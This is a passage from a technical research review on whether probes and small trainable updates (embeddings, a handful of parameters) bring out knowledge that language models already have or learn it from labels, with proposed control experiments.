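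Several later studies avoid fitting prompts to labelled facts. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, used BEAR, a set of 7,731 facts designed to avoid the lopsided answers of earlier tests. They put each candidate answer into a fixed template and checked which complete statement the model assigned the highest probability, then repeated this with paraphrases. *Inside-Out* (2025) used a hand-written instruction, which the researchers revised only until the models reliably named the right kind of thing, such as a person for "married to". They acknowledge that a carefully crafted instruction might have produced significantly higher scores.

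Balancing the answers in a test does not stop a model from favouring common ones. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) built a test in which every answer to a relation was equally frequent, and the models' predictions hardly changed. The five most frequent predictions for each relation still accounted for more than 52% of the predictions. But a prompt that always produces "bishop" gains very little accuracy on a balanced test.

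*Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs* (Wu, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tests factual knowledge without worded prompts. To ask for Einstein's year of birth, the researchers give the model a list such as "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein" and let it infer the relation from the examples. One reason they do this is that wording can reveal part of the answer. "X is elected Y", for instance, rules out professors. When models had to choose among 100 possible answers, their average accuracy was 78%, compared with 71% for hand-written prompts and 50% for prompts mined from text. The method trains no vectors, but the examples are still labelled facts from the relation being tested, so if most of them have the same answer, the model can infer from the list that this answer is common.

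## Does embedding training undermine the claim that a model already had the information?

Embedding training changes the hidden states that a model produces on ordinary text, so it undermines the claim that those states already contained the information. It does less to undermine the claim that the frozen blocks could already perform the necessary computation. Much of the dispute comes from treating these claims as one.

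### Bringing out or learning

One side argues that training the embeddings only reveals what the model already had. The blocks did not change, so they would have computed the same outputs before training if given the same input vectors. Zhong and Andreas state this view most clearly, writing that training the embeddings can only produce mappings that the network already implements, "up to a choice of encoding scheme". Similarly, someone who can multiply but reads only Roman numerals will fail a test printed in ordinary digits, and reprinting the test in Roman numerals lets them pass without teaching them to multiply.

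Others object that gradient descent adjusts the new embeddings to improve the score on labelled examples, so the embeddings may carry information about the answers as well as re-encode the input. The encoding argument would also apply to untrained networks. Suitable embeddings can make these networks do modular addition, so by that argument they already had the ability, and having it would reveal nothing about pre-training.

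A separate objection is that the frozen blocks never receive ordinary text in the new encoding. If only altered inputs can trigger a computation, the model may not use it to process ordinary text. Zhong and Andreas leave open whether fully trained models use the same mechanisms as models in which only the embeddings were trained.

There is evidence that a probe's score can rise without the model gaining new information. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, fine-tuned BERT to judge whether sentences are grammatical, then probed it for whether neighbouring words had been swapped. In the upper half of the model, accuracy rose by 4.7 points when the probe read only the first token, but by 1.5 points when it read the average over all tokens. Even after fine-tuning, the first-token probe was not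 significantly more accurate than the averaging probe on the original model. Fine-tuning had apparently moved information that was already available elsewhere to the first token.

This only partly supports the first side, because Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned on one set of labels and probed with another, whereas trainable embeddings are trained on the probe's own labels.

### Three claims and the evidence they need

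Showing that **role information is readable from ordinary hidden states** requires a strict probe that is run on inputs like those in pre-training and beats the same probe on a random model. Griffiths and Musolesi's per-layer probes come closest, but they use inputs containing the unfamiliar [SEP] and lack a random baseline.

A better test would drop the question and the separator. For their neuron analysis, Griffiths and Musolesi ran an automatic role labeller, which marks roles such as agent and theme for each verb. A strict probe could predict these labels from the hidden states of plain sentences, without a trained embedding to make the format work. The probe would need the hidden states of the noun and the verb together, since these models process text only from left to right. The labeller's mistakes (it scores 86.5 F1 on a standard benchmark) would add some noise.

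**Role information becomes readable after re-encoding.** This claim is weaker than the first and follows from it, since training can leave the embeddings unchanged. Supporting it requires a good score with trainable embeddings and some reason to think that the labels did not supply the answers. Allen-Zhu and Li had such a reason, because the same update failed on another pre-trained model. The semantic-role study has no comparable control.

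A probe cannot establish by itself that the model uses role information in normal operation. Belinkov explains that researchers train the probe separately from the model and score it without using the model's own predictions. In one experiment he reviews, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained models on data in which a property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' hidden states.

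Showing that a model uses information requires an intervention. Belinkov describes one by Giulianelli and colleagues (2018), who adjusted a language model's hidden states in the direction that improved a probe's prediction of subject–verb agreement. The model then did better on sentences designed to test agreement. The equivalent test for roles would alter the role information while the model reads "The dog bit the child. The one in pain was the", and check whether "child" becomes less likely as the next word.

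Griffiths and Musolesi ran experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia that fall short of such a test. They trained an answer head, set the neurons that respond to agents to zero, and measured the score again without further training. The agent score fell by 9.4 points in GPT-2 Small and by 0.8 in GPT-2 Medium, while disabling random neurons made almost no difference. They describe this as testing whether the neurons are necessary for using role information. However, the answer head was what used that information, so the experiment shows that the probe depended on those neurons, not that GPT-2 needs them to predict text.

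Trained embeddings make it even harder to infer from a successful probe that the model uses the information. The probe may read a direction that varies only with the new embeddings, so any intervention has to use the original ones. A model can also use role information in a form that a linear probe cannot read, so a failed probe doesn't refute the third claim either.

### How few trained numbers can bring out an ability?

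Recent studies have obtained large gains from very small updates, which seems to support the view that training brings out existing abilities. However, these studies changed weights inside the blocks, not the embeddings, and most scored the text the models generated, so they are more relevant to the general argument than to any particular probe score.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, replaced each weight matrix W in the blocks with

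W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the directions along which W acts most strongly, and the P matrices are random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which all the matrices in the model can share. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, and MATH-500 is harder.

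| Numbers trained | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average of six maths tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2% | 64.6% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 53.2% |
| 7.6 billion (all weights) | 91.7% | 78.2% | 55.2% |

Thirteen numbers achieved about two-thirds of the average gain from training every weight.

The headline gain is larger, from 76% to 91% on GSM8K. But the table lists the same model's baseline as 88.2%, a figure that Morris and colleagues took from another study. The two evaluations probably differed in how they prompted the model or extracted its answers. If so, much of the 15-point gain came from learning the test's format.

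*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports a similar pattern across several kinds of task. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the gap between the pre-trained and the fully fine-tuned model, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, used no gradients. They tried settings of one to eight numbers and scored each by how many training problems the model solved. With up to four numbers, this matched or beat reinforcement learning. When only one number can change, training can only pick a point on a line through the original model.

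Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best score, and that Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models. They note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pre-training. If so, the update would still bring out something the model already had, but that might be remembered solutions rather than an ability to reason.

In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, 29 worked solutions from another model were enough to recover substantial reasoning performance in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The 1.5- and 7-billion versions gained little or got worse. This fits another result from Morris and colleagues, whose model reached only 83% on GSM8K when its 13 trained numbers were learned by imitating worked solutions instead of from rewards. Griffiths and Musolesi's largest model has only 57 million block weights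 and was trained on labelled answers, so these studies give little reason to expect a small update to bring out all the information it has.

### Does a small update mean that little was learned?

The size of an update limits what it can store. Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits in total, far too few to store the answers to GSM8K's 7,500 training problems, so the arithmetic must have come from pre-training. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions.

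But 208 bits are enough to encode a short rule, such as preferring dates after "when", so a small update can still add useful information from the labels.

A large update to the embeddings doesn't show that the model learned a lot from the labels. Medium has 23.4 million trainable embedding weights, but the answers in the 2015 training set contain only about 100,000 bits of information. The labels can't add more than that, however many weights are trained, so they added at most about 0.004 bits per weight on average.

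Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure adaptation by program length instead of parameter count. They look for the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model. The program can contain trained weights, compressed training examples or a prompt. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) was enough for Olmo3-32B to score 72.2% on GSM8K, whereas none of the three pre-trained models they tested scored above 29.6% without adaptation.

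A short program is impressive only if the task would need a long one without the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accordingly define the information that a model contains about a task as

information = shortest program without the model − shortest program with it

Nobody can compute either length exactly, and they could not estimate the first one. When they tried their methods on untrained models, the best GSM8K score for Olmo3-7B was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% for the pre-trained version, so pre-training clearly contributed most of what that task needs. On an instruction-following test, the untrained model reached 26.6% and the pre-trained one 68.5%.

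Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025 that only linearly readable knowledge counts as already present, and measured how well a model does when only its final linear layer is trained. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also reject this idea. They found that training only the final layer gave neither short programs nor high accuracy on GSM8K. Their objection is fair if the question is whether pre-training made a task easy, but it doesn't help determine what ordinary hidden states contain, because a short program can change those states arbitrarily.

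Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure what training absorbs from the labels. For n training examples,

excess description length = (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

where ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i, in bits, just before it trains on that example, and L is its average loss on test data at the end. If four examples cost 9, 6, 4 and 3 bits and the final test loss is 3 bits, the model has absorbed 22 − 12 = 10 bits. With labels drawn at random for every example, each one costs about the same as a test example does at the end, so the result is close to zero.

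The measure is meant to distinguish bringing out an ability a model already has from teaching it a new one. When the model already has the ability, each further example should add less information than the last. When it has to learn the ability, the amount per example can rise at first, because the model must see several parts of the task before it can generalise. *Bits That Count*, which tested the measure on real models, found that bringing out an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one. Donoway and colleagues describe a controlled experiment in which first teaching a model a related skill, such as multiplication in a different notation, reduced the information needed for the target task by a factor of about 10 to 100.

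A few examples can also greatly reduce a model's uncertainty. If 1,024 rules seem equally likely and a label fits only one of them, the uncertainty falls by 10 bits, even if the label is just "yes" or "no". Such a label is very unlikely, though, and on average a yes-or-no label conveys at most one bit.

Researchers could apply the measure to embedding training using ordinary training logs. Even a strict probe absorbs some information because its answer head starts from random values, so they would need to measure how much more the model absorbs when its embeddings can train. But Donoway and colleagues stress that their measure doesn't show how predictions improved. A rule about dates that the embeddings learned from fifty examples could give the same result as an existing ability that training brought out.

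### Which tests could decide?

Four tests would help show whether a gain from embedding training came from access to the frozen blocks' existing abilities or from the labels. The table applies them to the semantic-role study.

| Test | Result that favours bringing out | Result that favours learning from labels | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels for each word, embeddings trainable | Real score far above the control score | Control score close to the real score | Proposal; done elsewhere with trained prefixes |
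| Answer words absent from probe training | Embedding training still helps | The gain disappears | Proposal; similar splits exist for other probes |
| Separator trained on an unrelated task, then frozen | Role score as high as with a role-trained separator | Role score falls to that of an untrained separator | Proposal |
| All combinations of random and pre-trained word vectors and blocks | Pre-trained vectors with random blocks score near 26 | The same combination scores near 45 | At most two of four done |

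The random-label test needs adapting because the answer to a role question is a stretch of text rather than a label for each word. One solution is to give every word a random rank for each question word and count the highest-ranked word in the sentence as the answer. These ranks stay fixed, whereas the random labels in Donoway and colleagues' control change from example to example and so never help on test data. A high control score would show that the embeddings can carry memorised information to the probe, but not that they did so on the real task. The prefix in *Probing via Prompting* suggests that a pre-trained model might well score high.

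Testing on unseen words is more direct but easy to get wrong. The tokenizer splits rare words into pieces that may occur in other words, so researchers have to hold out tokens, not words. The optimiser can also change the embeddings of tokens that never occur in the training data. Griffiths and Musolesi used weight decay, which shrinks every trainable weight a little at each step, normally including embedding rows that receive no other update. With their settings, 30 passes through the 2015 data would shorten an unseen row in Medium by about 10%. Restoring those rows to their original values before testing would solve this. Rare words are harder anyway, so a fair comparison uses a strict probe on the same questions. Even a gain over that probe could come from the question words, whose embeddings were trained.

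For the separator test, the unrelated task could be finding a named word in a sentence. The input would be a question such as "Where is 'park'?", then [SEP], then the sentence. The separator would learn to mark the boundary without being trained on any role labels. The test matters most for Tiny, where training the separator seems to add far more than it does in Medium.

A broader version would address the 12 to 13 points that come from the other embeddings. With the blocks frozen, researchers could train the whole embedding matrix on next-token prediction, using unlabelled strings of questions and sentences, then freeze it and fit a strict probe. The embeddings would adapt to the format without learning which words are answers. Most of the gain should remain if the unfamiliar format was the obstacle, while a drop back to about 31 would mean that the gain depended on the role labels.

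The four-way comparison would include pre-trained vectors with random blocks, the missing arm described in the discussion of random baselines. It would also include random vectors with pre-trained blocks, where all the model's information about individual words would have to come from the probing data. A score near 45 in that arm would show that training on the labels can give the embeddings nearly everything the blocks need from them. A low score would be harder to interpret, since 11,318 questions may be too few to learn a vocabulary from.
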